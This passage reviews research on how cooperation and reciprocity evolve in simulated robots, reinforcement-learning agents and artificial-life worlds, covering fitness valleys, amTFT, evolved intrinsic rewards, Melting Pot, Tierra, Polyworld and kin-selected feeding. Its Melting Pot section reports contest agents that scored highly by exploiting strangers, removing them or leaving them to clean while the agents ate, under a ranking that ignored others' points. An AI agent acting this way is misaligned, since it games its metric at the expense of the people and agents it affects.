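The ten populations that had evolved with a memory neuron contained a few robots whose helping depended on that neuron. These conditional helpers all had relatively low fitness and were present only because mutation kept producing them. Some were so attracted to their partner that they neglected to eat. Others collided with their partner and could not get away, or helped inefficiently.

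Biologists call this a fitness valley. Two behaviors both do well, but every gradual path between them passes through versions that do worse than the starting point. A population that has one behavior keeps it, because selection removes the intermediates before they can improve.

Many complex traits evolve without crossing such a valley because even a crude version helps its owner, and selection can refine it. Reciprocity, however, is beneficial only if a sizable share of the population already reciprocates competently. A clumsy reciprocator among defectors loses fitness by helping and gets nothing back, so selection doesn't make its descendants less clumsy. Before the robot experiment, André (2014) predicted this in *Mechanistic constraints and the unlikely evolution of reciprocal cooperation*, describing it as a bootstrapping problem in which the ability to cooperate and the ability to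 respond to others' cooperation must arise together, although neither is useful without the other.

To measure the valley's width, André and Nolfi selected for efficient conditional helping while also favoring similarity to the Selfish robot. The 62 reciprocators this produced differed from the Selfish robot at an average of 25 places in the network, and the closest differed at 15. They conclude that it takes at least 15 mutations to turn a defector into an efficient reciprocator, though their search may have missed closer ones.

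Fifteen changes are not many, since mutations hit about 14 of the 182 weights in each offspring at the experiment's mutation rate. However, there are about 3 × 10²¹ ways to choose 15 weights out of 182, and the chosen weights must also take suitable values. Many combinations would presumably work, but they would still be a tiny fraction of the total.

### The one-mutation assumption

Models of evolving game strategies usually avoid the valley by assuming that a single mutation can turn a defector into a reciprocator. In Nowak's model, for example, each mutant gets a random new strategy from the whole strategy space. With the settings he uses for many simulations, each of the four probabilities in a memory-one strategy has a one-third chance of landing at its lowest value and a one-third chance of landing at its highest, so one mutant in 81 is almost exactly tit-for-tat. In a population of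 1,000 with a mutation rate of 1 percent, such a mutant appears about every eight generations.

García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, tested how much depends on this assumption within a matrix game. They wrote each strategy as three binary digits for the first move, the reply to cooperation and the reply to defection, with 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Constant defection is 111 and tit-for-tat is 001. In one version of their model, any strategy could mutate into any other. In the other, a mutation could change only one digit, so tit-for-tat was two mutations from constant defection.

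Even this small distance greatly narrowed the range of conditions under which tit-for-tat was the most common strategy, and the population spent less time cooperating. A defector can get to tit-for-tat through 101, which defects first and then copies its partner. Among constant defectors, 101 always defects too, so it earns the same as they do and there is no fitness valley to cross. The robots' intermediate forms, in contrast, lost food.

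### Hunting a stag together

Reciprocity might be unusually hard to evolve because it requires remembering the partner. Cooperation in the Stag Hunt needs no memory, because cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator. Two hunters can each catch a hare alone for a small reward or catch a stag together for a large one, and a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing.

Bernard, André and Bredeche (2016), in *To Cooperate or Not to Cooperate*, simulated this game with two wheeled robots in an arena with nine hares and nine stags. To catch an animal, a robot had to stay close to it for 800 of a round's 20,000 time steps. A hare was worth 50 points. A stag was worth 500 points to each robot if both were in reach at the moment of capture, and nothing to a robot that caught it alone. A population of 20 first evolved in an arena with only hares, then for 3,000 generations with both animals.

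The researchers first simplified hunting to one gene with two versions, hare or stag, and all 30 runs switched to hunting stags. A stag hunter does better than a hare hunter if more than a tenth of its potential partners also hunt stags (0.1 × 500 = 50). In a population of 20, three stag hunters are enough to start the switch, since each has two others among its 19 possible partners, and chance will eventually produce three.

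They then gave the hunters neural networks with 410 weights, which had to produce the actual movements. Stag hunting evolved in only one run out of 30, and even there stags made up less than 30 percent of the catch. The researchers went on to remove one obstacle at a time:

| Hunters | Change to the experiment | Result in 30 runs |
|---|---|---|
| One gene | None | All switched to stags |
| Neural network | None | One partial switch |
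| Neural network | Random starting population instead of hare hunters | One clear switch; two runs with half stags |
| Neural network | A stag caught alone is worth 50 | Two full switches; three runs with over half stags |
| Neural network | Each hunter paired with its clone | Four full switches; two runs with over three-quarters stags |
| Neural network | Clones and a random starting population | Twelve runs with over half stags |

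Awarding 50 points for a stag caught alone removes the risk of hunting one. It should also make it worthwhile to join a partner already at a stag, since the hunter would get 500 points even if the partner never returned the favor. Yet in 25 of the 30 runs, the hunters still caught both kinds of animal alone. Pairing clones ensures that any mutant immediately has a partner with the same mutation, rather than having to meet one by luck, but cooperation still failed to evolve in most runs.

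The remaining difficulty was reaching the same stag at the same time. In every cooperative run, the hunters had evolved to circle each other, so that each kept its partner in view while both approached a stag. This maneuver takes several suitable mutations, and a partial version does not bring two hunters to the same stag.

In the Stag Hunt, the movements themselves were hard to evolve. The obstacle was somewhat different in the rescue experiment, where clones did learn to help. There the movements could evolve, but it was hard to make them depend on the partner's past behavior.

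### How far the results generalize

Small populations may be part of the explanation. Each Stag Hunt run produced 60,000 individuals and each rescue run with memory produced 200,000, compared with 2.5 million in each run by McNally and colleagues. Larger populations also did better in Nowak's matrix games. But population size can't be the whole explanation, because Bernard and colleagues used the same settings for the one-gene version, and all of those runs succeeded.

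The effect of much larger robot populations is harder to predict. They would produce more mutants, and so more chances of finding the right combination. But in a population of 1,000, Reciprocators would need about 280 robots rather than 28 to reach the required share, which is less likely to happen by luck. Nowak's larger populations don't settle the question, because his mutants never had to cross a valley. Rerunning the robot experiments with thousands of robots would test this directly.

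The networks were also simple, but evidently not too simple to cooperate. Artificial selection produced a working Reciprocator in the rescue experiment, and changing the number of hidden neurons made no significant difference in the Stag Hunt. The review *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* likewise describes robots that evolved cooperation using networks of only a few dozen neurons. Bernard and colleagues note that in the vast majority of such studies the partners were genetically related, which directly favors the evolution of helping.

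The outcome may also depend on the task. André and Nolfi say their results are not a general proof that reciprocity cannot evolve. Their setup made reciprocity easier in several ways, because partners stayed together, a stuck robot changed color, and a memory neuron kept track of past interactions. But collisions made it harder, and half-formed helping might have done less harm if the robots could have backed away from each other more easily. In the Stag Hunt, the number of prey mattered. With 6 animals instead of 18, two hunters were more likely to end up at the same one by chance, and in 9 of 30 runs more than 30 percent of the catch was stags. With 30 animals, cooperation never evolved. Letting the prey move and dodge made no significant difference.

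The robot experiments were meant to explain why reciprocity is rare among animals, but some researchers dispute that it is rare. Carter (2014, *The reciprocity controversy*) argues that skeptics define reciprocity so narrowly that almost nothing qualifies, and that fungi, plants, fish, birds, rats and primates all adjust their cooperation to what they get in return. André and Nolfi agree that some animals reciprocate, but consider it marginal outside humans. If Carter is right, real evolution crosses the valley more often than the robots did, or gets around it.

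Arnold argues more broadly in *Explaining Altruism* that hardly any of the many computer simulations of altruism have been used successfully in empirical research. Using robots with bodies only partly addresses this criticism, because the figure of 15 mutations applies to one simulated network and might correspond to very different distances in an animal's genome.

### Possible routes around the valley

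Since reciprocity exists, something must sometimes get it started. André and Nolfi tried two possibilities in the rescue task. They first started ten populations with robots that always helped, hoping that evolution would only have to make the help conditional. Selection quickly reduced helping before any robot became conditional. They then let ten populations evolve for 1,000 generations in which each robot met its clone half the time, followed by 1,000 generations with unrelated partners. In principle, a robot could have learned to recognize its kin by whether they helped. But helping did not keep varying between robots, so it could not distinguish kin from strangers, and reciprocity again failed to evolve.

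Neither attempt had any pressure favoring conditional helping. The researchers think such pressure could arise where some cooperation already exists as a by-product of self-interest and its benefits depend partly on what others do, but they did not test this in robots.

André's *Evolutionary parsimony* develops the idea theoretically, assuming that evolution always proceeds by the most probable beneficial mutation available, which is usually the smallest. For a mutant strategy S₂ to spread in a population of S₁, it must earn more against S₁ than S₁ earns against itself. In the robots' payoff table, Selfish earns 152 points against itself, while the two alternatives earn only 147 and 132 against it, so under André's assumption a Selfish population stays Selfish.

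The outcome can change in what he calls the investment game, where one player repeatedly decides whether to invest in a partner. Sometimes investing benefits the investor whatever the partner does, sometimes only if the partner chooses to give something back, and sometimes never. The investor does not know in advance which case applies, so it gains by investing once and continuing only if that proves worthwhile, even before any partners reciprocate. Its partner then has a reason to give something back, because otherwise the investment stops.

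Even so, the theory allows a population that initially never cooperates to evolve either full reciprocity or none when investing pays only if the partner gives something back. The outcome depends on which mutations are available.

Later work from the same group looked at partner choice, where individuals leave poor partners instead of retaliating. According to Ecoffet, Bredeche and André (2021), in *Nothing better to do?*, this can lead to cooperation when individuals live in a rich environment or are very efficient at extracting resources. There must also be enough potential partners that individuals lose little by refusing one, and cooperation must last long enough that accepting a poor partner is a real loss.

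*Policy search with rare significant events* (Ecoffet, Fontbonne and colleagues, 2022) tested whether an agent can learn to be choosy when willing partners are rare. The agent meets partners one at a time, both announce how much they would invest, and either can refuse. The first deal that both accept ends the episode, and the agent earns 5x + 5y − x²/2, where x is its own investment and y is its partner's. If both invest the same amount, the agent earns the most when each invests 10, which gives it 50 points, compared with 37.5 when each invests 5. An evolutionary algorithm learned equally well however rare willing partners were, but a standard reinforcement-learning method did much worse as they became rarer.

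These partners followed fixed rules the researchers wrote, so the experiment doesn't show that choosiness would evolve on both sides. The agents also had no bodies. They announced their investments as numbers and never had to find a partner, judge its effort by watching it, or move away from it.

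## Can reciprocity be rebuilt in games with many steps and many actions?

The simulated robots seldom evolved cooperation, partly because they also had to evolve difficult movements. In reinforcement learning research, agents instead learn the movements by trial and error in simple video games, while people or a separate evolutionary process supply the incentive to cooperate. These agents can sustain cooperation in games where no action is labeled "cooperate".

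### Cooperation as a property of a whole policy

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) argues that cooperativeness is a property of policies, the rules agents use to choose actions from what they observe, and not of single actions. A sequential social dilemma is a game of many steps in which some policies count as cooperative and others as defecting, and the payoffs from pairing them satisfy the conditions for a matrix-game dilemma.

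One of their games is Gathering. Two players walk around a grid and earn a point for each apple they collect, and a new apple grows in its place after a set time. Players can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other player for a while. Firing earns nothing in itself, but it leaves the shooter alone with the apples. With eight actions and 1,000 steps, one player has about 10^903 possible sequences of actions, so nobody could write a payoff table for all of them. The researchers recovered a small one instead:

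1. They trained pairs of agents in many versions of the game, varying how fast apples grew back and how long a removed player stayed out.
2. They took as cooperators the policies from versions with plentiful apples and short removals, which rarely fired. The defectors came from versions with scarce apples and long removals, and fired often.
3. They matched cooperators with cooperators, defectors with defectors, and one with the other.
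4. They averaged the points from many such matches to estimate R, S, T and P.

When the resulting payoff table was a social dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma. Two aggressive players take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples. A peaceful player facing an aggressive one gets no time alone with them, which is why P exceeds S.

Their other game, Wolfpack, also produced prisoner's dilemmas under some settings. Two wolves chase prey and earn more if both are close by at the capture. Larger neural networks made agents defect more in Gathering but less in Wolfpack, because aiming at a rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone. A payoff table doesn't include these differences in difficulty.

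In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a long future makes reciprocity worthwhile, but agents in both of these games defected more readily when they gave future rewards more weight. In Gathering, this is probably because removing a rival brings rewards only later. The agents also chose actions from their current view alone, so they couldn't retaliate for earlier attacks. Leibo and colleagues note that this kind of learning is a leading model of how animals form habits, and that their results cover only cooperation that arises "by habit".

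### Tit-for-tat without labeled moves

Giving agents a memory doesn't guarantee reciprocity. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, trained pairs of agents in the iterated prisoner's dilemma with a memory of one round, enough to play tit-for-tat. The agents learned to cooperate reliably only when the researchers changed the payoffs so that cooperating was best in every single round. Evolution has an advantage here because tit-for-tat mutants can become established by meeting each other, which can't happen when two learners gradually adjust to each other.

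Lerer and Peysakhovich, who worked at Facebook's AI laboratory, therefore built the reciprocity in. Their agent, approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), works like this:

1. **Learn to cooperate.** Two agents train together, and each receives the sum of both players' points as its reward.
2. **Learn to be selfish.** Two agents train together, and each receives only its own points.
3. **Measure deviations.** In the real match, amTFT starts with the cooperative policy. If its partner does something that this policy would not have done, amTFT simulates the rest of the game many times. Half the simulations begin with the partner's actual move and half with the cooperative one, and both players cooperate from then on. The difference in the partner's average points is its gain from deviating.
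4. **Keep a running total.** amTFT continues to cooperate while the partner's accumulated gain stays below a threshold.
5. **Punish and forgive.** Once the total passes the threshold, amTFT uses more simulations to find a number of steps, k, for which selfish play would cost the partner more than α times its gain, where α is above 1. It plays the selfish policy for k steps, resets the total and cooperates again.

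In the iterated prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs, a partner that defects once gains 5 − 3 = 2 points. It then loses 3 − 1 = 2 points in each round of mutual defection. One round of punishment would only cancel the gain, so with α slightly above 1, amTFT punishes for two rounds. A constant defector would earn 5, 1, 1, 5, 1, 1 and so on, averaging 2.33 points a round instead of the 3 it would get by cooperating.

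Unlike tit-for-tat, amTFT resumes cooperation after its punishment whatever the partner did in the meantime, so a constant defector can exploit it repeatedly. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest raising α after each punishment to limit this.

They tested the agent in Coins, where two players move on a 5 × 5 grid and earn a point for any coin they pick up. Taking a coin of the other player's color costs that player 2 points. The table gives the average points of the player in each row:

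| Player | Partner cooperates | Partner is selfish | Partner uses amTFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperative policy** | 68 | −56 | 65 |
| **Selfish policy** | 109 | 2 | 32 |
| **amTFT** | 69 | −14 | 63 |

A partner playing against amTFT earns 65 points by cooperating and 32 by acting selfishly, so it has a reason to cooperate. amTFT loses some points to a selfish partner, but far fewer than the purely cooperative policy does. The method also worked in a version of the video game Pong where the player who scored gained 1 point and the opponent lost 2. The cooperative policy in that game was to hit the ball gently back and forth.

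Comparing outcomes instead of actions helped agents keep cooperating in Coins. The researchers also built an agent that became selfish forever as soon as its partner made a move that its own cooperative policy wouldn't have made. Two such agents earned only 2 points each, the same as two selfish players, because many routes to a coin are equally good and each agent treated an unfamiliar route as betrayal. amTFT keeps cooperating because it estimates that a harmless change of route gains the partner nothing.

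In another test in Coins, an agent rewarded only for its own points learned from scratch against a fixed partner. It learned to cooperate with amTFT, but to grab every coin when its partner always cooperated or was always selfish.

### What amTFT needs that tit-for-tat does not

Tit-for-tat needs only the partner's last move, but amTFT needs a model of the game accurate enough to simulate what would have happened if the partner had cooperated. In the main experiments, amTFT could run copies of the game itself. Lerer and Peysakhovich also trained a network to estimate the partner's gains in Coins. This worked less well because the network has to estimate the value of moves that cooperative players never make, such as taking the other's coin, and its small errors add up over a long match.

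amTFT also needs a cooperative policy to compare its partner with, and the two players must agree on which cooperative outcome to aim for. The largest joint total is a natural choice in symmetric games like Coins. In other games, players could split the gains in several ways, and an agent that expects an equal split may treat a partner that maximizes the total as a defector. Lerer and Peysakhovich leave the choice of target to the designer, who can change the reward used in the first training step. Seeing everything the partner does is another requirement, and Peysakhovich and Lerer took up games with hidden information in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* (2017).

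The amTFT agent is more flexible than a lookup table, but it would still have trouble if the rules changed after training. It tracks how much the partner gains by deviating from the old cooperative policy. If a new rule made some other move better for both players, a partner that switched to that move would gain from it, and the agent would treat this as defection.

### Evolving what agents want

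In amTFT, people decide what the agents want during training. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, let evolution decide part of it. Their agents at the AI company DeepMind learned by reinforcement from the points they earned in the game plus an internal reward, u:

u = vᵀσ(Wᵀf + b)

Here f lists how many points each player has recently earned, with older points counting for less, and σ replaces negative numbers with zero. Evolution set W, v and b, the weights of a tiny network with two hidden nodes. Evolution could therefore make other players' success raise or lower an agent's reward, and the agent learned how to act to increase that reward.

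The researchers drew groups of five from a population of 50 agents to play two games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some players leave the orchard to clean a river, which earns them nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples, so a patch stops producing if the group picks all its apples. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) distinguishes two types of sequential social dilemma: public goods, such as Cleanup, and commons, such as Harvest.

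| Internal reward | Grouping | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | About 0 points for the group | About 400 points |
| None | By cooperativeness | No better | No better |
| Each agent has its own | Random | No better | Moderately better |
| Each agent has its own | By cooperativeness | High | High |
| One shared by the whole group | Random | High | High |

Under random grouping, the individual rewards tended to become selfish as they evolved. An agent rewarded for others' success might clean the river while the others ate, but selection depended only on the apples it collected itself. Grouping agents by cooperativeness fixed this, because cooperators then mostly benefited one another. But this requires measuring cooperativeness honestly. The researchers ranked agents by how much they had recently cleaned in Cleanup, and by how far they had fallen below the group's average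 score in Harvest.

The shared reward needed no such ranking. All five players had the same reward network, which was selected on the group's total points, while each player's policy was still selected on that player's own points. Selection on the group's total directly favors concern for others. This is the closest evolution comes here to producing a cooperative goal, and it depended on the researchers' choice to select on that total.

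The evolved motives differed between the games. In Cleanup, it was enough for agents to find other players' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, the reward network's two final weights had opposite signs, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a way to keep others from taking too many apples. They did not test a network evolved in one game on the other, but the difference suggests it would have done worse there.

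Their agents could also see everyone's exact points, which real agents rarely can. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) studies cooperation between agents that don't observe each other's rewards. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) studies the case where the rewards change.

### Meeting strangers in Melting Pot

Agents that train together can come to depend on one another's habits, as evolved strategies did with their training opponents. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a set of tests for this problem. Agents may train without limit in a game's physical world, called the substrate. The test then adds a background population of players that the agents have never met. Each combination of a substrate and a background population is called a scenario.

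In resident scenarios, the tested agents are the majority and have to deal with a few strangers. In visitor scenarios, they are the minority and may have to fit in with the majority's customs. A third kind of scenario fills the game with copies of one agent to show what would happen if everyone behaved as it does. The score is the average number of points per tested agent.

In the first results, agents trained to maximize the group's reward were often less robust among strangers than agents trained to maximize their own, which complicated the idea that a cooperative aim transfers better. A plausible explanation is that the group-reward agents had trained only with partners who shared their aim, and so had never had to protect themselves.

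*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a public contest based on four of these games, which DeepMind and the Cooperative AI Foundation sponsored in 2023. One game was a spatial version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which players gather tokens that represent cooperating or defecting, and the tokens they carry determine the payoffs when they meet. Teams could practice on 22 public scenarios, and the organizers ranked the 23 finalists on 51 hidden ones. Eight teams outscored the best earlier method.

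The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes the winning team's agents, which followed separate hand-written rules for each game and used no learning. In the river-cleaning game, the agents walked to the west wall and lined up. At step 35, the two nearest the water became cleaners and the others went to eat apples. In a game about claiming territory, the agents fired a harmless beam when they met, and if another player didn't do the same, they treated it as a stranger. Harper and colleagues' handshakers used their opening moves to recognize each other in a similar way. In the prisoner's dilemma game, the winning agents preferred tokens for defecting.

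Many high scorers did well at the strangers' expense, because the ranking ignored the background players' points. In one recorded episode, two teammates removed the only stranger from the game and then divided the territory. In another, agents began cleaning the river so that reciprocating strangers would join in, then stopped and ate apples while the strangers kept cleaning. Trivedi and colleagues found this problem was worse among hand-written rules than learned policies. They concluded that future contests should measure the effect on everyone. They also recommended ranking teams game by game, since the top two teams had excelled in a few games and done badly in others.

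*Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed the contest's results. The organizers had marked which of 16 cooperative abilities, such as reciprocity or forgiveness, each scenario required. Tešić and colleagues kept seven of these and estimated how well each entry did in scenarios that required a given ability and in scenarios that required none. The top entries stood out in scenarios that required none, while some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and at following conventions. The estimates are rough because some abilities were required in only a few scenarios, and a high score where no cooperation is needed may reflect general skill. Still, the contest's ranking is weak evidence about which agents cooperate best.

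*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes the successor contest, which uses language-model agents and still focuses on unfamiliar partners. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) used Melting Pot to test agents that predict what their partner intends to do. These agents outperformed the methods they were compared with, but in only one two-player mining game with three unfamiliar partners. Melting Pot keeps the physical world familiar, whereas *OpenSocialJax* (2026) evaluates how agents adapt when the environment of a social dilemma changes in open-ended ways.

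### Why only the principle carried over

An evolved tit-for-tat table can't play Coins. The table takes as input whether the partner cooperated or defected, and outputs either cooperate or defect. Coins provides the positions of players and coins, and requires a step in one of four directions. The networks that Harper and colleagues evolved have the same problem, since Coins doesn't record the cooperations and defections that they take as input. Leibo and colleagues point out that even policies trained in one Melting Pot game can't play another, because the observations and available actions can differ.

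Researchers could carry over a description of why tit-for-tat works. Lerer and Peysakhovich took four properties from it: the agent cooperates first, resists exploitation, forgives, and is easy for a partner to understand. They used the same construction in Coins and Pong but trained new policies for each game. Reciprocity in Melting Pot's background players is also written by hand. Short scripts choose a goal, such as cleaning, according to what other players do, and trained networks carry it out. Some of these players cooperate until a partner has defected a set number of times, then defect against it for good.

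In each case, a person first had to decide what would count as cooperating and defecting in the new game. Evolving strategies in a matrix game doesn't require this step, because the payoff table already has one row for each.

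## Does cooperation evolve in simulated worlds that have no payoff matrix?

The robots and video-game agents earned points that people had defined. Artificial life researchers, who build lifelike populations in software, can leave the points out. Their agents die if they run out of energy and reproduce if they gather enough. Nobody scores cooperation, but selection still operates because some agents leave more descendants than others.

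A tit-for-tat table can't work in a world without a payoff matrix, for the same reason that it can't play Coins. These experiments therefore test whether cooperation evolves from scratch. It sometimes does, most clearly between parents and offspring, but exploitation and killing evolve too.

### Programs that copy themselves

Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, described Tierra, a virtual computer inhabited by short programs. Memory, which holds 60,000 instructions, is their living space, and processor time is their energy. Ray wrote a single ancestor, 80 instructions long, that only copied itself. Random errors introduced variation. A program can write only in its own block of memory, but it can run code in other programs' blocks.

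Programs soon evolved to exploit this. Parasites had no copying code of their own and ran their neighbors' instead. Hyper-parasites then evolved that captured the parasites' processor time. Once hyper-parasites had taken over and most programs were close relatives, social programs appeared that could reproduce only in groups. They passed control of the processor back and forth, so each depended on its neighbors to finish copying itself. Ray's later account, *cheaters* (1995), explains that this ended when smaller programs settled between the social ones and captured control as it passed.

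Tierra has no instruction for helping, so the social programs are unusually good evidence that cooperation can arise in a form nobody designed. Ray could read their code and see that they depended on one another. It is less clear that cooperating put them at any disadvantage, because a program that relies on its neighbors' code can be shorter and quicker to copy.

### Polyworld

Yaeger's *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld* describes Polyworld, a simulated world from the early 1990s whose inhabitants have bodies, eyesight and brains. They live on a flat plain where food grows in random places. The program draws the scene from each organism's viewpoint and feeds a strip of the picture into its neural network, along with its energy level and a random number. Genes set the organism's size, strength, speed and network layout.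 Hebbian learning, which strengthens links between neurons that are active together, then changes the network's connections during the organism's life.

Seven output neurons control eating, mating, fighting, moving, turning, the width of the field of view, and the brightness of a patch on the organism's face. Every action and every neuron uses energy. To mate, two organisms must overlap and both activate their mating neurons, and each parent gives the child some of its energy. To fight, only one organism has to activate its fighting neuron. Fighting drains the victim's health, and the victim turns into food if its health reaches zero.

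Polyworld does use a score at the start. Until a population can sustain itself, the program tops it up, partly by breeding from organisms that scored well at eating, mating, moving and staying alive. The program stops doing this once there are enough births, but some populations never reach that point.

Several ways of life evolved repeatedly. "Frenetic joggers" ran straight ahead at full speed, always ready to eat and mate. "Edge runners" circled the border of the world, where they found mates and the remains of the dead. "Indolent cannibals" stayed close to their parents and offspring, mated with them, killed them and ate them. The cannibals were most common when parents did not have to supply their newborns' energy. Once parents had to supply it, cannibals appeared only in occasional, brief outbreaks near the corners.

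Yaeger tested whether the cannibals crowded together for the meat by making corpses leave no food. The colonies still formed, and he concluded that the main benefit of crowding was having mates nearby.

The closest thing to reciprocity appeared among the "dervishes", which spun in tight circles to avoid the world's deadly edges. Whole groups settled on similar levels of fighting, and changes spread through them in waves. Yaeger thought this suggested tit-for-tat, but neighbors that inherit the same tendencies would also behave alike. He reports no test of whether an organism's aggression depended on how others had treated it.

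In more varied populations, some organisms fled from attackers or fought back, and others followed one another in small swarms. Yaeger found no sign that organisms signaled with their lights, though he hadn't looked for it. The organisms had no way to share food. He proposed letting them pick up, carry and drop it, to give them a reason to cooperate beyond reproduction.

### Restraint in a shared pasture

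Most neuroevolution experiments restart the world every generation, which erases any damage the agents did to it. *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier, 2023) ran a world for a million time steps without a restart, so each generation inherited the land as its ancestors had left it.

The world is a grid of 400 by 200 cells. It starts with 330 agents and 16,000 plants, and holds at most 1,000 agents. New plants grow mainly beside existing ones. In the most fertile strip, a cell next to a plant is about 41 times as likely to sprout one as an isolated cell. Areas that agents strip bare therefore recover very slowly.

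Each agent sees a 15 × 15 square around itself and has a small neural network with memory. A plant supplies enough energy for 40 steps, and an agent can store three plants' worth. If it keeps its energy above a threshold for 140 steps, it produces one child on its own cell, with slightly mutated network weights. It dies after 200 steps below the threshold, or at age 650.

In three of the five runs, the system collapsed after several generations. In the run that Hamon and colleagues analyzed most closely, the growing population first ate most of the plants, leaving patches only in some corners of the map. After about 200,000 steps, some agents traveled long distances and ate whatever they came across, while others stayed near a patch, ate occasionally, and let it spread.

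To find out whether the second group was really holding back, the researchers put 50 evolved agents through small test worlds with few or many plants. Each agent was alone, could not reproduce, and faced plants that did not regrow. They divided time into windows of 20 steps and defined greediness as

G = (windows in which the agent ate) / (windows in which it could see a plant)

An agent that saw plants in ten windows and ate in four of them scores 0.4. Nine of the 50 agents were significantly less greedy when plants were plentiful than when they were scarce.

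The researchers then let agents reproduce in the plant-rich test world. Average consumption rose when new agents appeared, but the group later slowed down again and spread out among the plants.

This restraint is weak evidence of cooperation because the agents may have lost little by it. Each child takes 140 steps and an agent lives at most 650, so no agent can have more than four children, however much it eats. Energy above the storage limit is wasted, and an agent that leaves plants standing can eat their offshoots later. The nine agents held back even when they were alone and the plants couldn't regrow, so their restraint looks like a habit that had helped them in the earlier world, and it doesn't show concern for other agents.

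Restraint also depended on what earlier generations had done. In another run that survived, agents had destroyed nearly all the patches, so there was little left to conserve, and almost everyone became a traveler.

Children are born where their parents live, so a parent that eats less leaves more food for its own offspring. Hamon and colleagues suggest that this might have favored restraint but leave the question to future experiments. Testing it would require separating parents from their children.

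### Hamilton's rule in a feeding world

In *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution*, Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues (2024) studied a more obvious sacrifice, giving food away. The world has 100 × 100 cells and up to 2,500 agents. Agents start with 65 units of energy and lose 0.1 per step, plus 1 for every action. A plant gives 20 units. An agent with at least 85 units can use 30 to produce a child, which appears next to it. Agents younger than 100 steps are infants and cannot reproduce.

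The "feed" action transfers 20 units to the agent directly in front. Feeding a child does not help the parent survive. Agents have no memory, but they can see which neighbors are infants and which are their own children.

Hamilton's rule, which the biologist W. D. Hamilton published in 1964, gives the condition under which selection favors such an act:

rb > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper loses, b is the number the recipient gains, and r is their genetic relatedness. In this world, a child copies all of its parent's network with small mutations, and Taylor-Davies and colleagues put r at 0.98.

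Feeding always loses energy overall, because the parent uses 21 units, including the energy for the action itself, and the child gets 20. Feeding can be advantageous only if the energy helps the child reproduce more than it would have helped the parent.

Suppose the parent would otherwise have spent its energy on more children. The 21 units would have paid for about 0.7 of a child, so c = 0.7. Suppose also that only 20 percent of infants reach adulthood and that the population is stable. Each newborn must then leave one newborn on average, so those that grow up must have five each. If a meal raises an infant's chance of growing up by d, the infant gains 5d offspring, and the rule becomes

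0.98 × 5d > 0.7, or d > 0.14

One meal has to raise the infant's chance of survival from 20 percent to more than 34 percent. If 60 percent of infants survived without help, adults would need only 1.67 offspring each, and the meal would have to add 43 percentage points. It can add at most 40, so feeding can't produce a net benefit.

| Infants that survive unaided | Offspring per adult | Gain in survival needed |
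|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 14 points |
| 40% | 2.5 | 29 points |
| 60% | 1.67 | 43 points (impossible) |

If r were 0.5, as between a parent and child in a sexually reproducing species, the figure in the top row would double to 28 points. For an unrelated stranger, r is zero, and no benefit is large enough to favor helping. Relatedness means similarity beyond what two random members of the population share, so living among near-identical neighbors doesn't by itself make everyone worth helping.

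The example overstates how much some parents lose. A parent whose energy is near the limit of 200 would soon waste the surplus. When the population is at its maximum, parents can't turn energy into children until somebody dies.

### Measuring the cost and the benefit

Taylor-Davies and colleagues couldn't set b and c directly, so they made infancy harder in three ways. Infants got less energy from each plant, failed more often when they tried to eat, or failed more often when they tried to move. They first ran these worlds with the feed action disabled, and infant survival generally fell as the handicaps grew. They then restored the action and ran 20 simulations of 500,000 steps for each setting.

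They estimated the benefit by comparing the life spans of agents that had and hadn't been fed as infants. It was larger in the harsher worlds, and agents there fed others more. To check whether parents favored their own children, the researchers also had to allow for proximity, since a slow infant stays near its parent and may get fed simply because it is there. Their measure was

selectivity = (share of feedings that went to the feeder's own child) − (share of face-to-face encounters that were with its own child)

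If 70 percent of feedings go to the feeder's own children, who make up 50 percent of the agents it faces, selectivity is 0.2. Across all runs, the estimated benefit explained about 25 percent of the variation in the amount of feeding and 12 percent of the variation in selectivity (both on a logarithmic scale). Selectivity explained 71 percent of the variation in the amount of feeding, and agents fed others most in the worlds where they most favored their own children.

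The researchers then altered the conditions that let help reach relatives. Hiding which infants were an agent's own children weakened the link between benefit and feeding. Placing newborns at random locations weakened it much more, even though parents could still recognize their children, so local birth mattered more than recognition. In the rescue experiment with robots, pairing clones had an effect similar to that of local birth, because help went to a partner with the same genes.

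The estimate of the benefit is probably too high. An infant that survives to 100 steps has had more time to be fed than one that dies at ten, so fed infants would tend to outlive unfed ones even if the food did nothing. This bias may be greatest where many infants die young. The researchers also did not measure the cost to parents. They assumed that it stayed the same because conditions for adults did not change.

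A better measurement would block a random half of all feeding attempts within one population. Comparing infants whose meals went through with infants whose meals were blocked would give b, and comparing the agents that tried to feed them would give c. Disabling feeding for everyone can't give b or c, because it changes the whole population and how crowded the world is. Copying an agent into a test world gives more control, but the test world may lack features that affect the result, such as the regrowth that made restraint worthwhile for Hamon's agents.

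### Group defense, predators and extinction

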